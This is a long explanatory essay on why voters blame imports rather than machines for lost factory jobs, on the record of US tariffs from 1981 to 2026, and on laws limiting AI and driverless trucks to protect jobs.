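India restricted mills and driverless cars directly. In the United States and Western Europe, politicians who promise to protect factory workers blame imports more often than machines. By April 2020 President Donald Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, but "automation", "robot" or "technology" in only 29, by the count in Chaudoin and Mangini's *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (2021).

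Imports explain only part of the decline in factory work. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) cite an estimate that Chinese competition caused about 10% of the fall in American manufacturing jobs in the 2000s, or nearly 20% at most if indirect effects are included. They say that technology and changes in domestic demand mattered much more. Mancur Olson's theory explains why a few firms lobby for a tariff, but not why voters support a tariff that would benefit them little.

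### One closure, six causes

In the summer of 2018 Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik paid Americans a dollar each to take a short survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks. They dropped the fastest tenth of respondents and anyone who admitted not paying attention, which left 5,685 people.

Each participant read a news article about an invented garment plant with 900 workers. In six versions the plant was about to close, and an employee warned that many workers would become unemployed and the rest would have to accept lower pay. These versions differed only in the cause of the closure. A seventh group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no mention of job losses. Everyone then chose one response for the federal government: do nothing, give financial assistance such as unemployment pay or retraining, or restrict garment imports, for example with tariffs.

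| Cause of the closure | Chose import restrictions | Chose financial assistance |
|---|---|---|
| No closure | 10% | 68% |
| Labour-saving technology | 16% | 72% |
| Fall in demand | 17% | 70% |
| Bad management | 12% | 74% |
| Production moved to France | 25% | 64% |
| Production moved to Cambodia | 31% | 61% |
| Production moved to Cambodia, with a sentence on labour abuses | 30% | 61% |

The paper gives most of the assistance results as "persuasion rates", which the table converts into shares.

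Every cause of job loss except bad management clearly raised the demand for import restrictions. Di Tella and Rodrik describe the response to trade as two to three times as strong as the response to technology or falling demand. In the table, the rise was 6 percentage points for technology, 15 for trade with France and 21 for trade with Cambodia, so the response to trade with Cambodia was more than three times the response to technology.

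Most people in every group still preferred assistance, but reading about lost jobs hardly increased that preference. Support for assistance was never more than a tenth higher than in the group with no closure, and only bad management raised it by a statistically significant amount. When production moved abroad, support fell. The bad-management result makes sense if respondents noticed that a tariff helps owners as well as workers and did not want to reward the people who caused the closure.

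Political loyalty made a large difference. Among supporters of Hillary Clinton, Trump's opponent in 2016, 7% wanted import restrictions when there was no closure, 8% when machines had caused one, and 16% when the work had gone to Cambodia. Among Trump supporters, the figures were 17%, 25% and 56%. Clinton supporters who read about a loss to trade therefore wanted import restrictions about as often as Trump supporters who read about no loss. Di Tella and Rodrik conclude that a campaign with the right story can shift opinion easily.

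However, the survey did not let people choose to restrict the machines. Some people who read about automation may have chosen a tariff because it was the only option that might keep the plant open. That choice would not necessarily be a mistake, since a tariff can offset some of the job losses caused by machines.

### Nationalists and limits on machines

Stephen Chaudoin and Michael-David Mangini added the missing choice and proposed a reason why voters might want tariffs on imports but not limits on machines.

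In one model, an economic shock such as a new machine or cheaper imports raises total income but harms one group. The government can reduce the shock with a tariff or a limit on the machine's use, which gives up part of the gain in income. Or it can accept the shock and tax the winners to compensate the losers, though some of the money is wasted in the process.

In one of their numerical examples, two groups each start with an income of 10. The shock raises the winners' income to 22.5 and cuts the losers' to 7.5. Suppose the government wants to raise the losers' income to 8.5. Blunting the shock enough to do this would cut the winners' income to 17.5, whereas compensation would leave them with about 20.8. A voter who cares only about incomes would therefore start with compensation, and would blunt the shock only once compensation became so wasteful that each extra unit for the losers cost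 the winners five.

An economic nationalist also wants the country to make its own goods and export more than it imports. She values a tariff for its own sake, and because it restores some of the losers' income, she sees less need for compensation. But if the country is a leading exporter of advanced technology, limiting machines harms an industry she wants to succeed, so she leans towards compensation for jobs lost to domestically made machines. A politician can unite nationalist voters by opposing imports but would divide them by opposing machines.

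Chaudoin and Mangini tested these predictions in September and October 2020 with an online sample of 3,154 Americans. Respondents read about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan, where the jobs had gone to machines developed by American firms, to machines developed by foreign firms, to other American states or overseas. They rated three measures from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars, and rules limiting the replacement of workers by automation. The researchers calculated each measure's share of a person's total rating.

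When the article was about American machines, benefits received about 39% of the total, tariffs 32% and limits on automation 28%. When it was about jobs moving overseas instead, the share for benefits was 3.1 percentage points lower and the share for tariffs 1.5 points higher. When it was about machines developed by foreign firms, the share for limits on automation was 2.3 points higher and the share for benefits was again lower.

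These differences are in the direction the model predicts, but they are small. Sending jobs overseas instead of to another state did not significantly raise the share for tariffs, although the theory predicts that it would. The main results also do not separate nationalists from other people, so they test the theory's prediction for Americans in general, not whether nationalism is the reason. Even after reading that the jobs had been lost to American machines, respondents gave more weight to tariffs than to limits on automation.

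### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Surveys record what people say after reading an article. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) instead examines how people in 14 Western European countries voted between 1993 and 2016 when machines affected their own region.

The measure of a region's exposure to robots combines the jobs it had before industrial robots spread with the number of robots each industry later installed. If a country's firms add 10 robots for every 1,000 car workers and none in other industries, a region where a fifth of workers made cars has an exposure of 2 robots per 1,000 workers, and a region without car factories has none.

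A simple comparison of exposure to robots and votes could mislead. Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may be happier with established parties, and strong local unions might affect both robot purchases and votes. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig therefore predicted each country's robot purchases from purchases by the same industries in other countries, which local politics could hardly have influenced. They also compared regions only within the same country and election, so that a national scandal or recession could not explain the result.

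An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, roughly the typical gap between a region and the average, raised the radical-right vote share by 1.8 percentage points. The average share was 5.7%. The simpler comparison, which did not use the prediction from other countries, gave an estimate less than half as large.

The researchers then looked at about 98,000 individual voters. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because a car worker who lost his job to a robot may now clean a restaurant. The researchers therefore used employment patterns from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs a person of that age, sex, education and region would probably have held. They combined these estimates with scores for how easily machines could do each job and with the national growth in robots. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation raised the probability of voting for the radical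 right by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.3 points when the scores were based on workers' own expectations of technology.

The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), found that the result held after accounting for nativism, status threat, traditional values and globalisation. Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, summarised the effect as a 3.5-point gap between a person a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking and one three-quarters of the way up.

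The main difficulty with the individual measure is that it estimates a person's exposure partly from education, and less educated people may also vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. In the 2019 version, controlling for social class, personal values and attitudes to gay rights reduced the effect by about a quarter, though it remained clear. The researchers could not control separately for education, age and sex, because they had built the measure from them. The regional result does not have this problem, so the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

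It is less clear that these voters wanted tariffs. The study's main score for a party's nationalism counts manifesto statements about the national way of life, traditional morality, law and order, and multiculturalism, but not trade. When the researchers sorted parties by their views on trade and economics, the protectionist right gained from robots, while the pro-trade left and the free-market right lost. The protectionist left did not clearly gain, as it should have if protection from imports had been the main attraction.

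One possible reason is the weakening of trade unions, which used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) reports that union membership fell more in Western European regions more exposed to robots.

### Robots, Trump and people who stayed at home

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found in *Political machinery* that support for Trump in 2016 was significantly higher in US local labour markets with more exposure to robots, after considering rival explanations such as trade. They calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so many other small influences could also have decided the result.

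Robots also appear to have kept some people from voting. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, compared American counties at the elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016. Robots and Chinese imports had reduced household incomes by similar amounts, but turnout fell only where there were more robots. Each extra robot per 1,000 workers reduced the number of voters by about 13. The researchers estimated the total loss at about a million votes in each eight-year period. Chinese imports had no clear effect on presidential turnout and somewhat increased voting for the House of Representatives.

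An earlier study found that each such robot eliminated six jobs, so the 13 missing voters are about twice the number of jobs lost. Either discouragement spread beyond the people who lost work, or the estimate of 13 is too high.

The two American findings can both be true. Trump's share would rise if the people who stayed at home were mostly his opponents, or if some who still voted switched to him. County totals cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

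Marina Chugunova and her colleagues ran a survey experiment to find out why job losses from trade and from automation affected turnout differently. Respondents considered the two equally important, but thought layoffs due to automation were harder to avoid and that the federal government was less able to do anything about them. Political advertising may have reinforced this view. Areas exposed to robots received fewer and cheaper campaign ads, and the ads they did receive were more likely to discuss jobs lost to trade.

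### Misplaced blame or unfairness

Many researchers think workers who lose jobs to machines mistakenly blame imports or immigrants. If that is the whole explanation, telling people the true cause should remove the demand for tariffs. Voters may also object to some ways of losing a job more than others. They may regard competition with badly paid foreign workers as unfair but accept a new machine as progress.

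Di Tella and Rodrik favour the second explanation, because the articles they showed participants stated the cause of the closure and described the same job losses in each case. Random assignment makes that comparison strong. People who know why a plant is closing still want tariffs much more when the work has gone abroad, so ignorance of the cause cannot account for the whole difference.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that fairness is the reason. In a column about the study, *The protectionist instinct* (2019), Di Tella and Rodrik argue that chauvinism would have made Americans angrier about losing work to France, a richer rival, than to Cambodia. But prejudice against poor countries would also produce the stronger reaction to Cambodia that they found. Adding a sentence about child labour and unsafe factories did not increase that reaction overall, as it might have if concern about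 working conditions were behind it. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that readers may already have assumed such conditions. Clinton and Trump supporters seemed to react to the sentence in opposite ways, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiments also don't show how often people misjudge the cause of job losses in ordinary life, where closures often have several causes and no article states the correct one. Chaudoin and Mangini also think their results reflect more than ignorance, because their articles were clear, yet only 63% of respondents could pick the right cause from a list of four by the end of the survey. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would ask workers who had lost their jobs to machines what they blamed, tell some of them the true cause and see whether their support for tariffs fell.

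Some people turn against foreigners even when they know that machines are responsible for job losses. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz in which participants proposed laying off more immigrants when the reason for the layoffs was labour-saving automation than when it was a general restructuring.

The turnout study suggests a third explanation, that voters ask for whatever they think the government can deliver. Tariffs are familiar, and officials can collect them at the border. Voters may not know what a workable limit on machines would look like, especially if no candidate offers one. Even nationalist voters do not seem to oppose such limits in principle. An earlier version of *Political Machinery* (2017) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 85% of Americans favoured policies to restrict machines to hazardous jobs, though people agree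 to a limit more easily when nobody mentions its drawbacks.

### From an opinion to a tariff

Di Tella and Rodrik's online respondents averaged 37 years old, about ten years younger than American adults generally, and only a third lacked a college degree, compared with nearly two-thirds nationally. The researchers expected these differences to make their sample somewhat less protectionist, so the national demand for tariffs may be higher than they found. But respondents answered minutes after reading a single article and were not told that a tariff would make their clothes more expensive. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted or whether a warning about prices would have weakened it. Both experiments also took place before the recent political disputes over AI, which may have changed how voters see machines.

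The election studies avoid these problems, but they describe only one of many influences on voters. One of the European researchers made the same point to PsyPost, and a Brookings review gives automation a secondary role in the rise of extremism in Europe.

A vote for a protectionist party also does not put a tariff into law. Voters choose a whole programme, so someone who supports a party because of immigration strengthens it on trade too. Twelve of the 14 countries in the European study belonged to the European Union for most or all of the period, and the Union sets tariffs for all its members. A party that won a national election in one of those twelve could not have raised a tariff on its own. American presidents have more freedom because Congress has passed laws that let them raise many tariffs without a new vote.

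## Tariffs meant to restore American factory jobs since 1981

American factories employed about 19.5 million people in 1979 and fewer than 12 million in early 2010. The federal government's responses included a limit on Japanese car imports in 1981, repeated protection for steel, a tariff on washing machines in 2018 and, since 2025, tariffs on most imports. Such measures can restore jobs only if imports caused the losses and the returning factories still need many workers.

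### Productivity or imports

A common way to separate the effects of productivity and trade on factory jobs is to estimate how many workers a later year's output would have needed at an earlier year's productivity. In 2015, Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University calculated that the output of 2010 would have taken 20.9 million workers at the productivity of 2000, instead of 12.1 million. They attributed almost 88% of the decade's factory job losses to productivity and most of the rest to trade.

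The economist Susan Houseman of the Upjohn Institute, a labour research body, objects that such calculations do not measure automation. Suppose an industry has two plants with 100 workers each. One makes 100,000 lamps a year and the other 50,000, so average output is 750 lamps a worker. Imports then close the weaker plant. Average output rises to 1,000 lamps a worker without any new machines. At the old average, the remaining 100,000 lamps would have needed 133 workers, so the calculation attributes 33 of the 100 lost jobs to productivity, although imports caused all 100 losses.

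Houseman's other objection is that much of the measured growth in American manufacturing came from the computer industry, while output in most other industries grew slowly. Statisticians count a faster computer as more output, so a factory that makes the same number of machines appears to produce far more each year.

Economists usually study the effect of imports by comparing regions. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that places whose industries competed with Chinese goods lost more factory jobs than others, and attributed about a quarter of the national fall between 1990 and 2007 to that competition. Other estimates for the 2000s, noted in the previous section, are lower. Industrial robots alone also explain only a small part of the loss. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that they eliminated about 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007.

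The disagreement is therefore partly about what "productivity" includes. Houseman is right that the 88% figure overstates the role of machines. But even the higher estimates attribute less than half of the decline to Chinese imports, and factory work was shrinking as a share of employment long before China became a large exporter. Imports did the most damage in the 2000s and in particular towns.

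### Steel and the small electric mill

Steel has had more trade protection than most industries, and the cause of its job losses is unusually well documented. American mills employed about 500,000 people in 1960 and 100,000 in 2000, while their output fell only from 130 million tons to 110 million. Output per worker rose from 260 tons to 1,100. At 260 tons a worker, the mills would have needed about 423,000 people in 2000, so lower output accounts for some 77,000 of the 400,000 lost jobs and higher output per worker for the rest.

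Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, looked for the cause in census records of individual steel plants from 1963 to 2002. The older, vertically integrated plants made pig iron from iron ore and coke in a blast furnace, then turned it into steel in a second furnace. The newer minimills melt scrap in an electric furnace and can operate profitably on a much smaller scale. The average minimill shipped $153 million of steel a year and the average integrated plant $647 million, in 1997 prices.

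Integrated steel plants shipped 23% more per worker than minimills in 1963, and the two were level by 2002. But minimills needed much less equipment and earned a higher return on it. They began with simple products such as bars, and their share of hot-rolled bar rose from 24% in 1977 to 81% in 2002. The price of steel, after inflation, fell by half between 1982 and 2000.

The least efficient integrated plants closed, and by 2002 the survivors were on average as productive as the minimills. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attribute almost half of the steel industry's growth in total factor productivity directly to the arrival of minimills. They conclude that neither falling consumption nor globalisation was the main cause of the job losses.

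Houseman's point about weak plants also applies to steel, because closures raised average productivity. But the integrated plants closed in the product lines where they competed directly with minimills, so the competition that closed them was largely American, and a tariff could not keep it out.

The US government has repeatedly protected the steel industry from imports. It negotiated limits on foreign steel from the late 1960s and again in 1984. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30%, which he lifted the next year after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. President Donald Trump imposed a 25% tariff in 2018 and doubled it in June 2025. By November 2025, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues* (2026), importers of steel and aluminium products were paying duties worth 39.8% of the goods' value, the highest rate of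 any major product group.

Tariffs could add only a small number of steel jobs. If they led American mills to make another 30 million tons a year, the mills would need about 27,000 more workers at the productivity of 2000. The industries that buy steel are much larger, and Lydia Cox, in *The Long-Term Impact of Steel Tariffs on U.S. Manufacturing*, found that the Bush tariffs hurt their exports for years after the tariffs ended. Gary Hufbauer and Euijin Jung of the Peterson Institute estimated in 2018 that Trump's first steel tariffs would create 8,700 steel jobs and cost steel users $5.6 billion a year, or about $650,000 a job. Part of that money went to the steel companies as profit.

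### The limit on Japanese cars

In 1981 Japan agreed, under pressure from Ronald Reagan's administration, to export no more than 1.68 million cars a year to the United States. Because the limit kept Japanese makers from selling as many cars as Americans wanted, they charged more for each and sent larger, better-equipped models. As with the bicycle quota in the first section, much of the extra money buyers paid went to foreign sellers. American makers raised their prices too. Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution estimated in 1984 that the limit cost buyers nearly $160,000 a year for each job saved.

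The limit also gave Japanese companies a reason to build cars in America, where it did not apply. Honda opened a car plant in Ohio in 1982, Nissan followed in Tennessee, and Toyota began making cars with General Motors in California in 1984. The limit does not explain all of this investment, since Honda had announced its plant in 1980, before the limit existed. The plants created jobs, but many were far from the Michigan towns that had lost car jobs.

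### Washing machines

The washing machine tariff of 2018 is the clearest test of protection for a single product. It charged 20% on the first 1.2 million imported machines each year and 50% on the rest. Earlier duties had applied only to certain countries, so manufacturers had moved production to others. The 2018 tariff covered nearly all imports, which left them few ways to avoid it except by moving production to the United States.

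Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot found that Whirlpool and GE raised their prices even though the tariff did not apply to American-made washing machines. Dryer prices also rose, although dryers were not taxed, because shops usually sell washers and dryers as a pair. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, buyers paid just over $1.5 billion more a year, while the government collected $82 million in duty. The tariff created about 1,800 jobs, mostly because foreign manufacturers moved work to the United States.

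That comes to around $815,000 a job. This seems to be the buyers' bill minus the $82 million in tariff revenue, since 1,800 jobs at $815,000 each is about $1.47 billion. The figure still includes the extra profits of manufacturers and shops, which are a transfer from buyers, so the waste per job was smaller. But very little of what buyers paid went to the new workers.

### The tariffs of 2018 and 2019

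Trump's other tariffs of 2018 and 2019 were mainly on metals and Chinese goods. They raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21%, and China responded by raising its average tariff on American goods from 8% to 21.8%.

Flaaen and Pierce (2019), in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, separated the ways these measures could help or harm a factory. For each industry, they calculated how far the new tariffs covered competing imports, what share of its costs the tariffs raised, and what share of its sales faced foreign retaliation. They then compared monthly employment in industries with more and less exposure to each. The table, based on the August 2020 version of the paper, shows the effect of moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure.

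| Channel | Effect on the industry's employment |
|---|---|
| Protection from imports | up 0.4% |
| Dearer materials and parts | down 1.3% |
| Foreign retaliation | down 0.9% |
| Together | down 1.8% |

The gain from protection was estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero. Factory prices rose by 2.9%, entirely because inputs became more expensive, and unemployment rose in counties that relied on the affected industries. Output changed little, which Flaaen and Pierce attribute to a large backlog of orders.

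The damage from tariffs on inputs was widespread because so many manufacturers import something. Firms whose import costs rose had 65% of American manufacturing jobs, according to a study by Kyle Handley, Fariha Kamal and Ryan Monarch, summarised by ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute in Washington.

These comparisons between industries cannot give the national number of jobs lost. They also cover less than two years, and a defender of the tariffs could say that factories take longer than that to build. Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Help for the Heartland?*, answer that objection by following local labour markets to the end of 2023. The Biden administration had changed the tariffs little, so they were still in place then.

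Their measure of protection multiplies the share of an industry's output that it sells at home, the share of American spending on its goods that goes to each foreign country, and the logarithmic rise in the tariff on that country. Suppose an industry sells 80% of its output at home, and the United States puts a new 25% tariff on competing Chinese goods, which account for 20% of American spending on its products. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, so the industry's exposure is 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.223, or about 3.6. If it sold only half its output at home, the figure would be 2.2. A region's exposure depends on how many of its people work in each industry.

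Regions with more protection did not gain jobs or earnings, even after five years. Retaliation reduced employment at first, especially in farming, but that effect faded, and the government paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation. Because the study compares regions with one another, it would miss a gain or loss spread evenly across the country, but it rules out any sizeable revival in the places the tariffs were meant to help.

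Residents of the same places nevertheless moved towards the Republican party. They became more favourable to tariffs and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and 2024, especially where Chinese imports had done the most damage in the 2000s. They did not report that their incomes had improved. Autor and colleagues think voters rewarded Trump for confronting China, which fits the survey evidence that people object more to losing work to foreigners than to machines.

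### The tariffs in force at the end of 2026

Trump went much further after returning to office in January 2025. York and Durante of the Tax Foundation, a conservative-leaning research group, count more than 50 changes in tariff policy by early September 2026. Many resulted from a Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law of 1977 did not allow the president to impose tariffs. The government has since rebuilt the tariff system under older trade laws.

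| Measure | Rate | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency tariffs on nearly all partners | 10% to 50% | Struck down on 20 February |
| Temporary tariff on nearly all partners | 10% | Expired on 24 July |
| Steel, aluminium and copper, on security grounds | 50%, lower for some products and partners | In force |
| Cars and heavy trucks, on security grounds | 25%, lower for some partners | In force |
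| About 60 economies accused of tolerating forced labour | 10% or 12.5% | In force since 24 July, under legal challenge |
| 14 partners accused of excess factory capacity | 10% to 20% | Proposed on 25 November |

The proposed duties could begin in January. The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026) reports that China would face 20% and the European Union, Japan and South Korea 15%. Importers would pay the higher of these duties and the forced-labour tariffs. The forced-labour tariffs may not survive a legal challenge from small businesses, which told the Court of International Trade on 30 September that the government had not justified them, according to Law360's *Trump's Rationale On Forced Labor Tariffs Misses, CIT Told*.

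In the Tax Policy Center's *TPC Tariff Tracker*, McClelland and Wong estimate that the average US tariff rate is 9.8%. The Yale Budget Lab, which calculates the rate differently, puts it at 11.2% now and 13.9% if the proposed duties take effect, as Jeong (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. The rate was 2.5% when Trump took office.

Factory employment has recovered a little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows a rise of 13,000 jobs in November and 117,000 since a low in December 2025, or about 1%. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn questions how solid the recovery is, noting that the payroll company ADP's figures are almost flat and that even the official series shows very little recovery among production workers.

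The timing does not support the tariffs either. Factory employment reached its low at the end of a year of steep tariff increases, and the recovery came after the Court had removed the broadest of them. York and Durante estimate that the average tariff rate, before accounting for changes in behaviour, was 14.9% just before the ruling and 11.7% in September. The timing is weak evidence, though, because other things were changing too, including heavy spending on AI data centres. Figures for single months are also weak evidence. Furniture makers, who have had a 25% tariff since October 2025, lost 3,000 jobs in November, while metal producers gained 2,000.

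### What the tariffs cost now

York and Durante estimated in September that the tariffs cost the average household $840 in 2026. By late November, the Tax Foundation's figure had fallen to $820. McClelland and Wong expect the cost to be $970 in 2027. The Yale Budget Lab's August estimate was more than $1,000 a year for a typical household, according to ABC News' *Tariffs will cost US households over $1,000 a year* (2026).

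Most of this money is a transfer. The Tax Foundation expects the tariffs to raise about $110 billion in 2026, or about $840 for each of the country's roughly 130 million households. In principle the government could return this revenue to them, and it already has to refund about $166 billion from the emergency tariffs, by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. It disputes a court order that covers every importer who paid, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

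York and Durante estimate that the tariffs will eventually reduce national output by 0.4%, or over $100 billion a year at the economy's current size, and hours worked by the equivalent of 345,000 full-time jobs. The metals tariffs account for 89,000 of those jobs and the vehicle tariffs for 85,000.

The job figure should be read with care because the Tax Foundation's model assumes that tariffs make a wage buy less, so people choose to work fewer hours. The model is not designed to show unemployed workers finding jobs in a reopened factory, which is what the tariffs' supporters expect. It also omits the harm from more expensive imported machinery and from workers moving into less productive industries. Still, studies of the 2018 tariffs also point away from a net gain in jobs, so the burden of proof lies with those who expect one. Without a net gain, a cost per job saved cannot be calculated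 for the policy as a whole.

### Do tariffs bring robots?

Protection can make machines worth buying, as it did for the hypothetical bicycle makers and for French cotton spinners during Napoleon's blockade. American officials expect today's tariffs to bring automated factories too. In April 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told CBS News that the work of putting tiny screws into iPhones would come to America and that "it's going to be automated", with Americans employed to maintain the machines. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the same month that the new plants would be "smart factories" and that the country had all the workers it needed for them.

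An example shows the economics behind these statements. Suppose a product costs $10 in labour to assemble in Asia and $60 in the United States, and shipping is free. With a $20 tariff, American hand assembly is still $30 more expensive than the import, so the factory does not move. If robots can do the work in America for $25, the same tariff makes robot assembly $5 cheaper than the import, and production returns with few workers. Without the tariff, it would have stayed in Asia. Only a tariff of more than $50 would make American hand assembly cheaper than importing, and even then the owner would prefer the robots.

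Research on production returning from abroad is consistent with this reasoning. In *Robots, Reshoring, and the Lot of Low-Skilled Workers*, Astrid Krenz, Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik compared manufacturing industries across countries and found that one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a 3.5% increase in production brought home. Wages and employment rose for highly skilled workers but not for less skilled ones. Hamid Firooz, Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu similarly concluded that firms respond to trade uncertainty by bringing production home, but that this need not bring back jobs or raise wages when firms can automate.

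Neither study isolates the effect of a particular tariff. Tariffs may lead companies to buy robots, or robots may lead companies to bring production back, and either would produce the same correlation. LG opened its Tennessee washing machine plant soon after the washing machine tariff began, and in 2023 the World Economic Forum put the plant on a list of the world's most advanced factories, largely for its automation. But this doesn't show how LG would have built the plant without the tariff.

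Tariffs also make automation more expensive. The duties of 2018 and 2019 fell overwhelmingly on parts, materials and the machines that factories use, because the government wanted to spare consumers. Mary Amiti, Sang Hoon Kong and David Weinstein found that firms more engaged in trade with China invested less after the announcements, and another study cited by Flaaen and Pierce found that uncertainty over trade policy reduced investment generally. The government has also planned extra duties on Chinese ship-to-shore cranes and other cargo-handling equipment, but has suspended them until 9 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026). A tax law of July 2025 makes automation less expensive by letting companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment immediately.

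It is also unclear whether firms modernise faster under competition or behind protection. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found that European firms facing more Chinese imports adopted computers and filed patents faster, but Autor and others found that American firms patented less as Chinese competition increased. If the American result is the better guide, protection could help firms pay for new technology. The car makers had the money in the 1980s. General Motors set up a robot company with the Japanese firm Fanuc in 1982 and spent billions on automation over the decade, with disappointing results.

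The evidence suggests that tariffs affect which machines firms buy more than whether they mechanise. A duty on a finished product encourages firms to build automated plants at home, but duties on steel, parts and machinery discourage investment in every plant that uses them. The United States has imposed both kinds at the same time. The steel industry lost most of its jobs to better technology during a period of repeated import limits.

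### The case for the tariffs

Some of the strongest arguments for the tariffs do not depend on the number of jobs. A country that cannot make steel, drones or medicines may be unable to get them in a war, and national security is the legal basis for the metals tariffs. An automated mill serves that purpose as well as one with many workers. But the tariffs are much broader than national security requires. The 2018 metals duties soon applied to Canada and the European Union, which are allies, and a subsidy for a few essential plants would not raise costs for every manufacturer that buys metal.

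Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, argues on grounds of fairness that the 14 partners hold down wages and subsidise their factories, thereby "eroding America's manufacturing base". Cheap goods normally benefit the country that buys them, whatever makes them cheap. But if a foreign government subsidises an industry until its rivals elsewhere close, buyers may later face a single dominant supplier. That risk is a good reason to protect particular industries for a time, but it does little to justify taxing nearly everything from 60 economies.

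Tariffs can also be bargaining tools. South Korea accepted quotas on its steel in 2018 in exchange for a permanent exemption, and the rates proposed for Vietnam and India depend on their completing trade deals. Some drug companies pay lower duties because they have agreed to produce in America or limit their prices. Using tariffs this way conflicts with the aim of bringing factories back, because a company planning a plant that will run for twenty years needs a tariff that won't be negotiated away. Fifty tariff changes in under two years make that hard to count on.

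For the people affected, regional decline is the most persuasive argument for tariffs. Pittsburgh was the tenth-largest American city in 1950 and the 52nd largest in 2000. Economists long assumed that workers displaced in such places would move or find other jobs, but research on Chinese imports showed that many did not. The 2018 tariffs were a poor answer to this problem because the protected regions gained no jobs from them, although nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

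Some skills come only from making things. Engineers who work beside a production line notice problems and improve the design, so a country that stops making a product may lose the ability to make its successor. Réka Juhász limits her argument for temporary protection to countries behind the technological frontier, but American firms are behind in some industries, including batteries and shipbuilding.

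The joint car plant in California shows how such learning can happen. General Motors closed the factory in 1982, and Toyota reopened it two years later with its own methods and largely the same workforce. By 1987, according to a study of the world car industry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the plant needed 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, against 31 at a comparable General Motors plant and 16 at one of Toyota's in Japan. Most of the gain came from better organisation, and the plant had less automation than General Motors was installing elsewhere. The import limit had helped bring a more efficient competitor into the country, and American workers learned from it.

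## Laws and contracts against replacement by AI and driverless vehicles, 2023 to 2026

A tariff cannot help a truck driver in California, because imports pose little threat to his job. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that can now write, draw, answer telephone calls and drive, poses a greater threat. Since 2023, unions have asked employers and legislators to limit the use of the technology. The resulting measures fall into five kinds with very different effects on jobs, though politicians describe most of them as protecting workers from AI.

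| What the measure does | Example | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a human in the job | Bills for a human operator in every heavy self-driving truck in California | Keeps the job while the rule lasts |
| Forbids a use of AI | Hollywood's ban on counting digital copies towards the minimum number of extras | Keeps some jobs |
| Demands notice of AI layoffs | California's SB 951 | None directly |
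| Regulates how AI manages staff | California's SB 947 | Guards against unfair dismissal, not replacement |
| Taxes or limits AI itself | A proposed halt to new data centres | Might slow replacement everywhere |

Only the first two kinds come close to make-work rules, and much depends on whether the person is still needed. A safety driver does necessary work in a truck that has not yet been proven safe. If the truck later proves safe without him, his job becomes unnecessary, like that of the fireman on a diesel locomotive.

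### A driver in every truck

California's legislature has twice passed a bill to keep human drivers in heavy trucks. The first, in 2023, covered self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds, from delivery vans to the largest articulated trucks, and would have banned them from public roads unless a human driver was on board. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who leads the state's union federation, told Fortune (2023) that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

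The state Assembly passed a nearly identical bill the next year by 70 votes to 1, and Newsom vetoed that too, according to Transport Topics' *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill*. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) pointed out that 35 jurisdictions already allowed tests of heavy self-driving trucks and that only California actively prohibited them. He preferred to let the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) write safety rules. The Assembly's margin was far above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden one for more than forty years. Members could therefore please the unions by voting for the bill without expecting it to become law.

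The requirement would have affected investment more than the firemen's agreement of 1937 did. A diesel with an unneeded fireman was still cheaper than steam, but a self-driving truck with a driver would have little to recommend it except safety. Suppose a driver costs $1 a mile and self-driving equipment costs 30 cents. A driverless truck saves 70 cents a mile, but with a driver on board it costs 30 cents more than an ordinary truck. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026) reports industry representatives as saying that driverless trucks can run nearly 24 hours a day because they need no rest breaks. A truck that had to carry a driver would lose much of that advantage.

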